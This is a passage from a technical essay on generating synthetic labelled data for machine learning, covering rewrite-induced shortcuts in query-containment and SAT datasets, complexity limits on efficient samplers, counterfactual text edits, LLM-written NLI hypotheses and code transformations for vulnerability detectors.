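| Positive | Add a conjunction to p | p gains no results |
| Positive | Split a variable in q | q loses no results |
| Positive | Delete a conjunction from q | q loses no results |
| Negative | Merge two variables in q | On some database p returns a result that q lacks, and q gains no results |
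| Negative | Add a conjunction to q | q gains no results |
| Negative | Split a variable in p | p still returns the result that q lacks |
| Both | Shuffle the conjunctions of p or q | Order does not affect the results |

Deleting a conjunction from p would also keep a negative pair negative, but it is not on the list. A program that deletes or splits must make sure that every variable the query returns still appears in some conjunction.

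### How the counts drift apart

The rewrites for positives make p stricter and q looser, while those for negatives do the reverse. This can turn a balanced seed set into one whose counts predict the label.

The positive seed is the pair above. For the negative seed, keep q and change p to R(a, b, c) ∧ S(b, c, d). The rows of p now start with different values, so q finds no match. The two seeds have the same number of variables and conjunctions on each side. Three rewrites of the positive seed might be:

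1. Merge d into c in p, which gives R(a, b, c) ∧ S(a, c, c).
2. Split x in q, which gives R(x, y, z) ∧ S(w, u, v).
3. Add R(b, b, c) to p.

Three rewrites of the negative seed might be:

1. Merge v into u in q, which gives R(x, y, z) ∧ S(x, u, u).
2. Split b in p, which gives R(a, b, c) ∧ S(e, c, d).
3. Add R(y, y, z) to q.

Both labels are still correct, but the counts no longer match.

| | Variables in p | Variables in q | Conjunctions in p | Conjunctions in q |
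|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seeds | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Positive after three rewrites | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative after three rewrites | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A program can now label both pairs by checking which query is longer. The constraint levels that μ was designed to balance now also differ between the pairs. If we count only the variables that occur, the ratio of q's level to p's was 0.8 in both seeds, but it is now 0.33 in the positive pair and 1.9 in the negative pair.

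Conjunction counts give the more consistent signal. An added conjunction can introduce new variables, which partly offsets the effect of merging. Splitting is also unreliable, because each occurrence of the chosen variable gets the new name with probability 1/2. A variable that occurs once can be renamed but not split, and one that occurs twice is split only half the time.

The difference D, the number of conjunctions in p minus the number in q, can only rise in positives and only fall in negatives. Suppose all seeds start with the same D and the generator picks each permitted rewrite equally often, counting the two shuffles separately. For positives, two of the six rewrites raise D, and for negatives, one of the five lowers it. After k rewrites, D is unchanged in (2/3)ᵏ of the positives and (4/5)ᵏ of the negatives. The rule "positive if D has risen, otherwise negative" is then right with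 probability

1 − (2/3)ᵏ / 2.

| Rewrites since the seed | Positives with a higher D | Negatives with a lower D | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 49% | 85% |
| 5 | 87% | 67% | 93% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 99% |

Seeds of different sizes would make D less informative, while the variable counts would add information, so the table is not an estimate for the actual dataset. It does show that counting can come close to the reported 94.2% with only a few class-specific rewrites. An LSTM reads one token at a time and could learn to keep such a count.

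This explanation is consistent with the lower accuracy on the other two test sets. D is always 0 in the exhaustive set and always 2 in μ(10, 8), so it cannot separate the classes in either. Variable counts still vary in both sets. In μ(10, 8), pairs in which q has more distinct variables are probably positive more often, and rewriting strengthens the same tendency, so a network that relied on variable counts might stay somewhat above chance.

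But the network may instead have learned a real test of containment that works only on easy pairs. Making p stricter and q looser moves a positive pair further from the point where containment would fail, and the rewrites for negatives move them further from the point where it would hold. Rewritten pairs should therefore tend to be easier than fresh pairs from μ. Testing the network on rewritten positives and negatives with identical counts could distinguish the two explanations. If it still scored about 94%, the counts could not be the main reason for its success.

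### Rewrites that move both classes in the same direction

The simplest repair is to use only rewrites that are valid for both classes. Shuffling and renaming qualify but add little variety. Replacing a query with an equivalent one adds more. Suciu gives the example

Q(x) = E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) ∧ E(x, w),

where Q(x) means that the query returns x. The last conjunction is redundant because w can always take the same value as y, so the first two conjunctions alone give an equivalent query. Removing redundant conjunctions requires a search for a homomorphism, but adding them does not: a generator can copy any conjunction and replace some of its variables with new ones. If it adds equally many to positives and negatives, the conjunction counts stay balanced.

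This equivalence assumes that a query returns each result only once. Most real database queries keep duplicates, and Suciu points out that even repeating a conjunction can then change the answer.

Duan and colleagues found that, for satisfiability, pretraining with rewrites valid for both classes greatly reduced the number of labels needed. Yehuda and colleagues used no such rewrites except shuffling, so their experiment does not show how well these rewrites would work for containment.

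Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, use a known satisfying assignment to rewrite satisfiable formulas in another way. They may add or remove any literals, as long as each clause keeps at least one literal that the assignment makes true. If x is true in the assignment, for example, the clause (x ∨ y) can become x or (x ∨ y ∨ z). Removing y makes the formula harder to satisfy, but it stays satisfiable because the assignment still works. In unsatisfiable formulas, they may remove literals if at least one remains in each clause, or change clauses outside a subset that is unsatisfiable by itself.

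Geisler and colleagues choose the edits that most increase a network's error. They found that small edits easily caused errors in the networks they tested, and that training on the edited formulas could improve robustness and generalisation. This supports choosing rewrites that expose a network's weaknesses, but choosing them this way does not guarantee balanced counts. Their method adds whole clauses only to unsatisfiable formulas, so a network trained on many such edits could learn to associate extra clauses with the unsatisfiable label.

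The same idea could give positives in query containment the rewrites that Yehuda and colleagues reserve for negatives. If the generator stores the homomorphism from q to p, it can:

- merge two variables in q that the homomorphism sends to the same variable in p;
- add a conjunction to q that the homomorphism sends to an existing conjunction of p;
- split variables in conjunctions of p that no conjunction of q maps to.

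In the positive seed above, both z and u map to c. Merging them gives q = R(x, y, z) ∧ S(x, z, v), which has one fewer variable and still contains p. The generator could then change the counts of positives and negatives in the same direction and at the same rate. This extension is untested, and it might introduce other cues, because the added parts of q would always resemble parts of p.

### Matching counts and shortening chains

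Another fix is to keep the original rewrites and balance the counts afterwards. Dropping examples works only where the two classes overlap. If all seeds start with the same D, rewritten positives and negatives overlap only where D has not changed. After three rewrites, 30% of the positives can still be matched with negatives, and after ten, less than 2% can. The remaining examples would also be mostly those the generator had only shuffled, merged or split.

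Seeds of different sizes would waste less. To make positives with ten conjunctions in p and eight in q, a generator could start from positives in μ(8, 8) and add two conjunctions to p. To make negatives of that size, it could start from negatives in μ(10, 6) and add two conjunctions to q. Both classes would then have the same conjunction counts, though the generator would have to match their variable counts too.

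Neither version has been tested directly on query containment. The closest evidence on dropping examples comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose rule-reasoning network did better on data from another sampler after they balanced the number of rules. For satisfiability, Gal and colleagues match counts during construction by drawing clause lengths and variable frequencies for both classes from the same benchmark statistics. Their network learned more from matched formulas than from unmatched ones, but the comparison tested the effect of resembling the benchmark, and their unsatisfiable formulas still contained an easily spotted contradiction.

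Making shorter chains is easier. A generator can return to the seed for each new example instead of rewriting its latest output, which limits the drift to a few rewrites. But under the assumptions in the table, the counting rule is already right 67% of the time after one rewrite and 85% after three. Short chains also produce examples closer to their seeds, so a large dataset needs more calls to the solver. Yehuda and colleagues did not report results for different chain lengths.

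### Keeping each seed's family on one side of the split

Rewriting creates a second problem when researchers divide the data into training and test sets. All 100 members of a seed's family have the same label, and many have similar structure. If a random split puts 10% of the examples in the test set, each test example has on average 89 relatives in the training set. A network can then label it by recognising the family, without deciding containment or even counting conjunctions. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the seeds before rewriting them, so that each family is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

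This fairly tests whether the network can handle new seeds, but it does not remove the drift in counts. New families drift in the same way as the old ones, so a network that relies on the counts would still score well. Testing on fresh data from the same procedure, as in the 94.2% test, therefore cannot detect that reliance, even if every seed is new.

The evidence for splitting by family comes from other kinds of data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, recommends grouping each source record with all its derivatives before the split. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) does this for photographs of data-centre hardware. It groups near-duplicate images by comparing 64-bit summaries of their appearance, and keeps augmented copies with their source unless the group would exceed 500 images. Under a random split, 75% of the test images would have a member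 of their group in training, compared with none under the group split.

Such overlap can raise scores considerably. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) cites a study of eye scans in which improper splitting inflated classification scores by 0.07 to 0.43. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) found that 41 of 128 test sets in the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series, are not independent of their training sets. In one of them, 37% of the test series also occur in the training set. Removing such duplicates from the training data lowered accuracy on several datasets.

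*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) separates the effect of synthetic examples from other mistakes in preparing data. It examines a dataset of telephone customers, which researchers often balance with SMOTE, a method that creates new examples of the rarer class by interpolating between existing ones. Correcting the imbalance before the training-test split inflated test accuracy when done with SMOTE, but not when done only by giving the rarer class more weight in training. The inflation therefore came from the synthetic examples, which can carry information about a test example into the training set.

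For queries, splitting by seed does not fully separate the training and test sets, because two seeds can lead to the same pair under different variable names. In their entailment data, Evans and colleagues removed test formulas that matched a training formula up to renaming. A generator of query pairs could apply the same check after rewriting, ignoring variable names and the order of conjuncts.

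## What fast generators provably cannot produce

Labelling random examples with a solver can produce every example of a given size, but it takes too long for large examples. Planting and rewriting are fast, but they restrict what the generator can output. Yehuda and colleagues proved that no fast generator can produce every labelled example of the hardest problems, provided that NP and coNP differ, as most researchers believe.

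### Efficient and complete samplers

In their definition, a sampler takes a length n, makes random choices, and outputs an example of that length with its correct label. A sampler is efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of n. It is complete if, at every sufficiently large length, it outputs every positive and every negative example with nonzero probability. Both standards are lenient, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ counts as efficient and a complete sampler may output some examples with extremely small probability.

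A program can generate any formula by choosing random clauses, but labeling it is difficult because this process doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable.

An efficient sampler can cover every satisfiable formula but not every unsatisfiable one. Planting picks an assignment first and then builds a formula that it satisfies, so it can reach any satisfiable formula. Unsatisfiable formulas have no satisfying assignment to start from.

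### Random choices as a certificate

Suppose an efficient sampler outputs a formula w with the label "unsatisfiable", and let z be the random bits it used. Anyone who has both w and z can check the label:

1. Run the sampler again on the length of w, taking each random bit from z.
2. Check that the output is w.
3. Check that the label is "unsatisfiable".

The sampler never mislabels a formula, so a formula that passes these checks must be unsatisfiable. The sampler also runs in polynomial time, so it uses only polynomially many random bits z, and rerunning it on z is fast. These bits are therefore a certificate for the label. The same argument works for satisfiable formulas.

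In the planted data of Gal and colleagues, for example, every unsatisfiable formula contains eight contradictory clauses on three variables, and the random bits record which three. Other generators give certificates that are harder to read, but repeating the run always verifies them. A certificate only has to exist, so it doesn't matter here that finding z from w alone may be very difficult.

Let A be the set of positives that the sampler can output and B the set of negatives. When the task is to tell A from B, both answers have short certificates, so Yehuda and colleagues place the task in both NP and coNP. Satisfiability is probably not in coNP, since no known type of short certificate covers every unsatisfiable formula.

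### Why an efficient sampler must leave examples out

If NP and coNP differ, no efficient sampler for satisfiability is complete. If one were complete, B would contain every unsatisfiable formula above some length. Each of these formulas would have a short certificate, so satisfiability would be in coNP. A fast program can translate any problem in NP into satisfiability, so every problem in NP would then be in coNP, and the two classes would be equal.

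The argument works for any NP-hard problem, meaning one to which every problem in NP can be reduced. For entailment, the two classes are reversed. A sampler can cover all the non-entailments by planting a situation in which A is true and B is false, but it must miss some entailments.

In *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems* (1990), Sanchis had already proved the central step for methods that construct examples by guessing. Yehuda and colleagues applied her result to random data generators by replacing each random bit with a guess, then extended it from NP-complete problems to all NP-hard problems.

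Research on proof length helps describe the missing formulas. *Disjoint NP-Pairs and Propositional Proof Systems* (Glaßer, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) defines a proof system as any fast procedure that turns proofs into the statements they prove and can produce every true statement. It also gives Cook and Reckhow's theorem that a system with short proofs of every true statement exists only if NP = coNP. A sampler of unsatisfiable formulas resembles a proof system in which the random bits are the proofs, except that all its proofs are short. The sampler therefore misses every unsatisfiable formula that has no short proof of the kind it uses.

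Combining efficient samplers does not make them complete, because a program that picks one of ten at random is itself an efficient sampler. However, for any given formula, a programmer can write a sampler that produces it by including it in the code. Each sampler misses infinitely many formulas, but these could be a tiny share of all formulas of their length. The theorem does not apply at a fixed size, where a program could store a table of all examples and their labels.

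### A sampled task can still be hard

Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the sampled task is not NP-hard and is therefore strictly easier than the original problem. But a problem that is not NP-hard can still be hard, as examples built from factoring show.

Choose two random primes p < q, each with about 1,000 binary digits, and multiply them to get N. The rules of multiplication can be written as a formula F whose only solution is a pair of numbers x and y with x · y = N and 1 < x < y. This solution must be x = p and y = q. Now pick a random position i between the first and last digits of p, which are always 1. Exactly one of the formulas

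F ∧ xᵢ and F ∧ ¬xᵢ

is satisfiable, where xᵢ is true if digit i of x is 1. The generator knows which one, because it chose p. With small numbers, N = 143 = 11 · 13 has the smaller factor 1011 in binary. Its third digit is 1, so the satisfiable formula is the one that requires x₃. For N = 221 = 13 · 17, the smaller factor is 1101, and the satisfiable formula is the one that requires ¬x₃.

This generator is efficient and always labels correctly. The two formulas differ in a single literal, like the pairs used to train NeuroSAT, but the generator makes them without a solver. Anyone with a classifier that made no errors on them could use it to find p digit by digit, and so factor N, in about 1,000 queries. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer. The generator covers only a tiny part of satisfiability, since all its formulas describe multiplication.

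Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, similarly describe code-breaking as deciding whether a hidden message, read as a number, is at most some value M′. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values recovers the message. Glaßer and colleagues add that if secure public-key cryptography exists, so do tasks in which members of both classes have short certificates but no fast classifier can separate the classes.

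Other sampled tasks are much easier than they look. Suppose a generator makes examples for the clique problem, where the task is to decide whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. For a positive, it plants k such points. For a negative, it must guarantee that no such group exists. An obvious way is to plant a colouring, by giving each point one of k − 1 colours and linking only points of different colours. No group of k mutually linked points can then exist, because it would need k colours.

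Deciding whether a network contains such a group is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether such a colouring exists. Yet Glaßer and colleagues report that a polynomial-time algorithm, based on results by Lovász and Tardos, can tell the two kinds of network apart. That algorithm therefore classifies every network this generator can produce, however carefully its designer matches the numbers of points and links.

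### Promise problems and two kinds of reduction

The conclusion that a sampled task is not NP-hard also depends on what "NP-hard" means. A classifier for the sampled task must be right on A and B, but it may give any answer on examples the sampler never outputs. Even and colleagues called such a task a promise problem, because the solver is promised that the input belongs to a certain set. *On Promise Problems* (2005) surveys later uses of the idea, such as describing how hard it is to approximate an answer. NP and coNP contain only ordinary problems, which have a right answer for every input, and some facts about these classes fail for promise problems.

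A many-one reduction translates each example of one problem into a single example of another, keeping the answer the same. A Turing reduction can call a solver for the other problem many times, and each call can depend on the earlier answers.

The distinction matters in an example from Even and colleagues. The input is two formulas, with the promise that exactly one is satisfiable, and the task is to decide whether it is the first. Both answers have certificates, because a satisfying assignment for the first formula proves "yes" and one for the second proves "no". But a program that solves this task can also solve satisfiability. Given any formula, it fixes the variables one at a time. At each step it compares the formula with the next variable set to false and the formula with it set to true, and keeps the one that its answer indicates is satisfiable.

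In the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), setting x to either value leaves y, so both versions are satisfiable. This breaks the promise, but either answer works. Setting y to false then makes the formula false and setting it to true makes it true, so the promise holds and the answer must be right. The procedure always ends with a satisfying assignment if the original formula is satisfiable, and otherwise the final check fails.

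This promise problem is therefore NP-hard under Turing reductions, even though both its yes and no answers have short certificates. If an ordinary problem had both properties, NP would equal coNP. Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, warns that this conclusion does not seem to follow for promise problems.

The corollary of Yehuda and colleagues is correct for many-one reductions. If a fast translation sent every satisfiable formula into A and every unsatisfiable one into B, the random bits used to generate a formula's translation in B would certify that the original formula was unsatisfiable. NP would then equal coNP.

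The question is open for Turing reductions. The example with two formulas does not settle it, because a sampler's random bits certify that it could have produced a given example, but nobody knows a short certificate for the promise that exactly one formula is satisfiable. Even and colleagues conjectured that no promise problem with certificates for "yes", for "no" and for the promise itself is NP-hard. Glaßer and colleagues still listed this conjecture as open in 2014. Proving it would be a major result, because it implies that NP and coNP differ.

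The question is settled when a fast program can recognise which examples the sampler could have produced. In that case, results by Even and colleagues rule out Turing reductions too, again assuming that NP and coNP differ.

### A language classified by its first bit

Yehuda and colleagues also describe an extreme case, in which every efficient sampler produces examples that a classifier can label by reading one bit. They start from a set of strings L₁ that efficient programs almost never hit: the probability that such a program outputs a member of L₁ shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. They then define a new problem, L₀, by adding one bit to the front of each string:

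| First bit | Rest of the string | Label in L₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not in L₁ | Positive |
| 1 | In L₁ | Negative |
| 0 | In L₁ | Positive |
| 0 | Not in L₁ | Negative |

An efficient sampler for L₀ almost never outputs a string whose rest is in L₁. Nearly all its positives therefore start with 1, and nearly all its negatives start with 0.

All this would also be true if L₁ were empty. L₀ would then be the set of strings that start with 1, so the first bit would obviously determine membership. The example is interesting only if L₁ is NP-hard, which would make L₀ NP-hard too.

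The paper states that L₁ is NP-hard, but its proof has a gap. The appendix builds L₁ from strings that a certain slow program rarely outputs and shows that efficient programs rarely output them either, but it never connects L₁ to satisfiability or any other NP-hard problem.

The gap looks difficult to close. Suppose a many-one reduction translated satisfiable formulas into members of L₁. A program could then choose an assignment, build a formula satisfied by it, and translate that formula. Each step is fast, so the program would efficiently generate only members of L₁, which the definition of L₁ rules out. This argument assumes that longer formulas translate into suitably longer strings, as they do in ordinary reductions, and it does not cover Turing reductions.

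The paper also claims that the first bit can be made useless on almost all inputs of the full problem, but this contradicts the construction. Drawing a string uniformly at random is itself efficient, so only a vanishing share of all strings can be in L₁, and the first bit gives the right label for almost every input.

Faragó (2016), in *Roughly Polynomial Time*, proves a weaker result that does apply to familiar problems. It covers every problem in which a program can attach arbitrary extra information to an example without changing its label, which includes all the natural NP-complete problems known. For each of them there is a generator that works as follows:

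1. Draw a random binary string of odd length.
2. If a positive is wanted and the number of 1s is even, or a negative is wanted and the number is odd, flip one bit.
3. Apply a fast, reversible recoding that turns strings with an odd number of 1s into positives and the others into negatives.

For size n, the generator samples from at least 4ⁿ equally likely examples without needing a solver. But a program can classify all of them by reversing the recoding and counting the 1s. A generator can therefore produce many different, correctly labelled examples of an NP-complete problem without producing any hard ones.

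Faragó shows only that such a generator exists for each problem, not that every generator is like this. A network might also fail to find the rule. Even without the recoding, the transformers that Butoi and colleagues trained had trouble recognising an odd number of 1s.

### When a slow solver supplies the seeds

Yehuda and colleagues extend their claim to generators that rewrite seeds labelled by a slow solver. Their proof covers only samplers that run in polynomial time from start to finish, so whether the claim holds depends on how many seeds the solver supplies.

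If there is one fixed list of seeds, the program can store it along with the labels, which makes the program an ordinary efficient sampler. The certificate for a rewritten example is the seed's position in the list and the random choices made during rewriting, so the limits apply in full.

If the solver supplies a new list for each length, no single program contains all the seeds, but anyone with the right list can still check the certificates. If the lists grow no faster than a fixed power of n, a complete sampler would give every unsatisfiable formula a short certificate that can be checked using a short list. This would not prove NP = coNP, but complexity theorists consider such a result almost as unlikely.

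The limits no longer apply if the solver keeps labelling new seeds for as long as the generator runs. The random bits then don't allow a fast check, because repeating the run means running the solver again. If the generator does no rewriting, this is the slow method of labelling random formulas, which is complete.

*Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) studies generators that have to imitate a given distribution of problems. A generator only has to solve the problems it makes, so it may be easier to find than a general solver. The paper shows that every search problem in NP has a generator if the generator can use a perfect solver. It also proves that, without such a solver, randomised generators of a certain type can exist only for problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof that a randomised check can verify.

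In practice, solvers run with a time limit. Suppose a generator draws random formulas, stops the solver after n³ steps on each one, and discards those that remain unsolved. This sampler is efficient, and its task is even easier than the general theorem implies, because the same solver with the same limit classifies every formula in the dataset.

### Missing examples and learned shortcuts

These theorems cannot establish why the query containment network scored worse on data from outside its generator, although Yehuda and colleagues present them as the reason. They describe what happens as the size of examples grows without limit, while the queries in the experiment had at most ten conjunctions. They also don't involve networks or surface features. One possible explanation is the drift in conjunction counts, which comes from using different rewrites for positives and negatives. A generator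 that changed the counts of both classes at the same rate would avoid this drift but would still be incomplete.

Shortcuts also appear where the theorems don't apply. Forward chaining solves SimpleLogic problems quickly, and both samplers that Zhang and colleagues used are efficient and complete. Yet BERT, when trained on data from one sampler, learned rules that failed on data from the other. By contrast, the generator for the factoring formulas is far from complete but leaves no known shortcut for most of the digits.

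A network trained on an easier task may also work outside it. Cameron and colleagues trained a network only on small formulas, and it worked on much larger ones. Yehuda and colleagues accept that their results concern the supply of data and do not determine what a network can learn from it. They suspect that many NP-hard problems behave like L₀ to a lesser degree, and that efficient samplers for these problems either leak the label or produce a task solvable in polynomial time. The clique generator with planted colourings is consistent with this conjecture, which remains unproven.

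### Ways around the limit

The theorems apply only to programs that output labels. Yehuda and colleagues therefore exempt reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error without labelled answers. Contrastive pretraining also benefits because it uses mostly unlabelled formulas, which a fast program can draw from the whole problem. Methods that enlarge a labelled set by altering its examples are not exempt, even if they also use unlabelled data, because they are samplers themselves.

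Another option is to train on a small set labelled by a solver. Yehuda and colleagues conjecture that a network that learns an NP-hard problem this way must contain an exponential-time solver. The network would learn to translate the problem into a form that solver can handle. The pretrained networks of Duan and colleagues learned from few labels and contained no solver, but the formulas used were too small to test the conjecture.

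Many applications don't need to cover every instance of a problem. Yehuda and colleagues mention elastic image matching, an NP-complete problem in which one image is stretched to align with another, yet neural networks are very good at recognising images. An incomplete generator can also produce varied and hard problems. Sanchis followed her theorem with *Generating hard and diverse test sets for NP-hard graph problems* (1995), which gives efficient methods for making test problems with known answers.

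Gal and colleagues designed their generator to imitate one target benchmark, so it doesn't need to produce every possible formula. They use its output to supplement, not replace, solver-labelled formulas.

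## Rewriting text, code and images when the label may change

The rewrites for formulas and queries were proven to preserve the label, but nobody can prove that a paraphrased film review is still positive or that an image generated from a prompt for a waterbird shows one. Generated text, code and images can therefore be mislabeled, and they can also contain surface features that reveal the correct label.

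### How label errors build up

Suppose each rewrite reverses an example's true label with probability ε, while the generator keeps copying the old label. Let cₖ be the share of examples whose recorded label is correct after k rewrites. A label is correct after the next rewrite if it was correct and the truth did not flip, or if it was wrong and the truth flipped back:

cₖ₊₁ = (1 − ε)cₖ + ε(1 − cₖ).

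Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives cₖ₊₁ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(cₖ − 1/2), so each rewrite shrinks the distance from chance by the factor 1 − 2ε. If all the seed labels are correct,

cₖ = (1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵏ) / 2.

If each rewrite has a 2% chance of flipping a binary label (ε = 0.02), and each version is made from the previous one, 98% of labels are correct after one rewrite, 83% after ten and 56% after fifty. If all ten versions are made directly from the seed instead, 98% of the labels are correct for every version.

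An error rate of about 2% is realistic when careful people rewrite text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews and rejected about 2% of the results, either as spam or because the sentiment had not changed.

The formula assumes that both labels flip equally often. If each rewrite has a 2% chance of making safe code vulnerable but never fixes vulnerable code, then after ten rewrites 18% of the examples labelled safe are actually vulnerable, while the vulnerable labels are all still correct. A network trained on this data would learn to classify some vulnerable code as safe.

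Some label error does little harm. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) trained networks on synthetic pairs of images and captions and got similar results after removing the pairs that people had judged wrong.

### Edits that reverse the label

Paraphrases that keep the label teach a network to ignore changes that don't matter, while minimal edits that reverse the label teach it to notice changes that do. Kaushik and colleagues asked workers to reverse the sentiment of reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

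The original and the edited review form a matched pair. Workers had no reason to change words such as "horror" or "romantic", so these words occur equally often with each label in the combined data. The table shows accuracy in percent for a bidirectional LSTM and BERT.

| Training reviews | LSTM, original test | LSTM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
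| 1,700 edited | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The edited test favours networks trained on edited reviews, so tests on text from other websites are fairer. On those tests, training on the combined set usually gave better results than training on the same number of original reviews. The LSTM's score rose from 65.9% to 82.7% on Amazon reviews and from 55.3% to 68.7% on tweets. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text, gained 4 to 5 points.

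Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs from SNLI. When workers rewrite only the premise, the same hypothesis occurs once with each of the three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier should be right a third of the time. One such classifier, trained on all of SNLI, scored 69.0% on original pairs and 15.4% on pairs with rewritten premises. There are two rewritten pairs for every original, so its overall accuracy was 33.3%. Rewriting the hypotheses instead does not guarantee this result.

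### What the edits leave out

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared 8,300 of these sentence pairs, most of them edited, with 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. RoBERTa did no better on text from other genres when trained on the edited set than when trained on the ordinary one. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 seed pairs they were made from did help, but adding new pairs helped just as much. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

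Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that matched pairs can backfire because they balance every feature the editor leaves unchanged, including features that should affect the label. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "the two children are eating" to "the two children are drinking". The verb now separates the labels, while "two" occurs with both. A network trained on such pairs may learn to ignore numbers and then miss the contradiction in "the three children are eating".

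Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model with genuine features, whose relation to the label is stable, and spurious ones, whose relation disappears in the test. Both kinds predict the label equally well in training. Let a be the share of the genuine signal carried by the features that editors change. Working through the paper's definitions, the squared difference from the ideal model's predictions averages 1/6 without edited data and

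(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with it. Editing every genuine feature (a = 1) removes the error, but editing features with a fifth of the signal doubles it to 1/3. The edits help only if a exceeds 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77, which doesn't follow from their definitions, but the conclusion that narrow edits can do harm is sound.

Their experiments support this. They sorted the SNLI edits into six kinds and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time. After training on insertions, it scored 79.3% on test pairs made by insertion but 55.0% on those made by changing a negation. After training on the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, it scored 74.9% and 69.3% on the same two tests. Mixing more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples held fixed, improved accuracy on text from other genres. On that text, training on edited data gave higher accuracy than training on ordinary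 data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

Editing also made negation a stronger shortcut for predicting contradiction than it was in the seed examples, because workers often insert "not" or "no" to create a contradiction. On examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues found a similar loss when the test hypotheses ended with "and false is not true", a phrase that doesn't change the label.

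Larger edits may cover more features. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews more freely while keeping them similar to the originals. In some settings, training on these rewrites worked better than training on the human edits. However, machine edits need more checking. *CORE* (2022) describes human-supervised examples as generally free of label noise, unlike its own automatic ones.

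### Examples written by language models

A language model can also write examples from scratch, given a premise and the label it should aim for. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) measured how much label information such hypotheses contain. Its researchers had language models produce three datasets in the style of SNLI, then trained classifiers on hypotheses alone. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had reported the same main result, shown here for classifiers trained on human-written SNLI:

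| Hypothesis-only classifier | Tested on SNLI | Tested on GPT-4's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (naive Bayes) | 64% | 82% |
| BERT | 72% | 88% |

The cues that human writers leave in SNLI thus predicted labels even better in GPT-4's sentences, which the classifiers had never seen. GPT-4 may have reproduced the human patterns or exaggerated them. The language models also added cues of their own. For example, a hypothesis beginning with "There" was usually an entailment in their data, but not in SNLI. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples did much better on another's than on SNLI, so combining several language models would probably not remove the cues. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the cues may be stronger or weaker in text from current ones.

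### Code that behaves the same

Renaming a parameter or adding a comment in code cannot create or remove a security flaw, so a correctly programmed rewrite preserves the label, just as renaming the variables in a logical formula does. However, the seed examples' original labels may be wrong. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, checked 100 functions that a widely used dataset labels as vulnerable. They confirmed a flaw in 68, found none in 23 and could not decide on 9.

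They then tested six neural detectors of that period, including CodeBERT, with eleven transformations that preserve a program's behaviour. These included renaming the function, reordering its parameters, inserting code that never runs and adding comments. On the dataset above, the detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy before any transformation.

| Transformation in training | Transformation in testing | Average change in accuracy |
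|---|---|---|
| None | One | −2.5 points |
| The same one | The same one | −0.7 points |
| A different one | One | −3.2 points |

Training detectors on the transformation used in the test restored an average of 69.0% of the lost accuracy, while training them on a different one increased the loss by an average of 30.2%. On a second dataset, Risse and Böhme measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. Training on the same transformation restored 66.2% of the lost F1, and training on a different one increased the loss by 77.5%. The 77.5% is an average of each detector's percentage increase, which can be large for detectors that had lost very little. The average F1 loss grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points.

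The detectors had learned to ignore only particular edits. Training on a random mix of the other transformations recovered part of the performance lost on one left out, but some of the transformations are similar to each other, such as the several that add comments.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how unstable the detectors are. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 transformations to functions from the same dataset, and two of the same detectors changed their predictions in 49% of cases, about as often as if they were guessing at random. Accuracy can stay nearly level because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. The studies used different transformations, so their figures are not directly comparable.

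For a harder test, Risse and Böhme paired 13,100 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. A detector that gives both functions in a pair the same label scores 50%. After ordinary training the six detectors averaged 43.4%, so they must have reversed the labels in more pairs than they labelled correctly. Training on such pairs raised the average to 59.8%, but those detectors scored only 55.9% on the ordinary test.

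Wrong labels cannot explain scores this low. If a function labeled "vulnerable" has no flaw, a perfect detector classifies both versions as safe and is marked correct on one of the two. Even if all 32 unconfirmed functions in the sample of 100 were safe, a perfect detector would still score 84%.

### The "real or synthetic" cue in images

Photograph collections often link an object to its background. Suppose a training set contains 95 landbirds on land, 5 landbirds on water, 95 waterbirds on water and 5 waterbirds on land. An obvious repair is to generate 90 images for each of the two rare groups:

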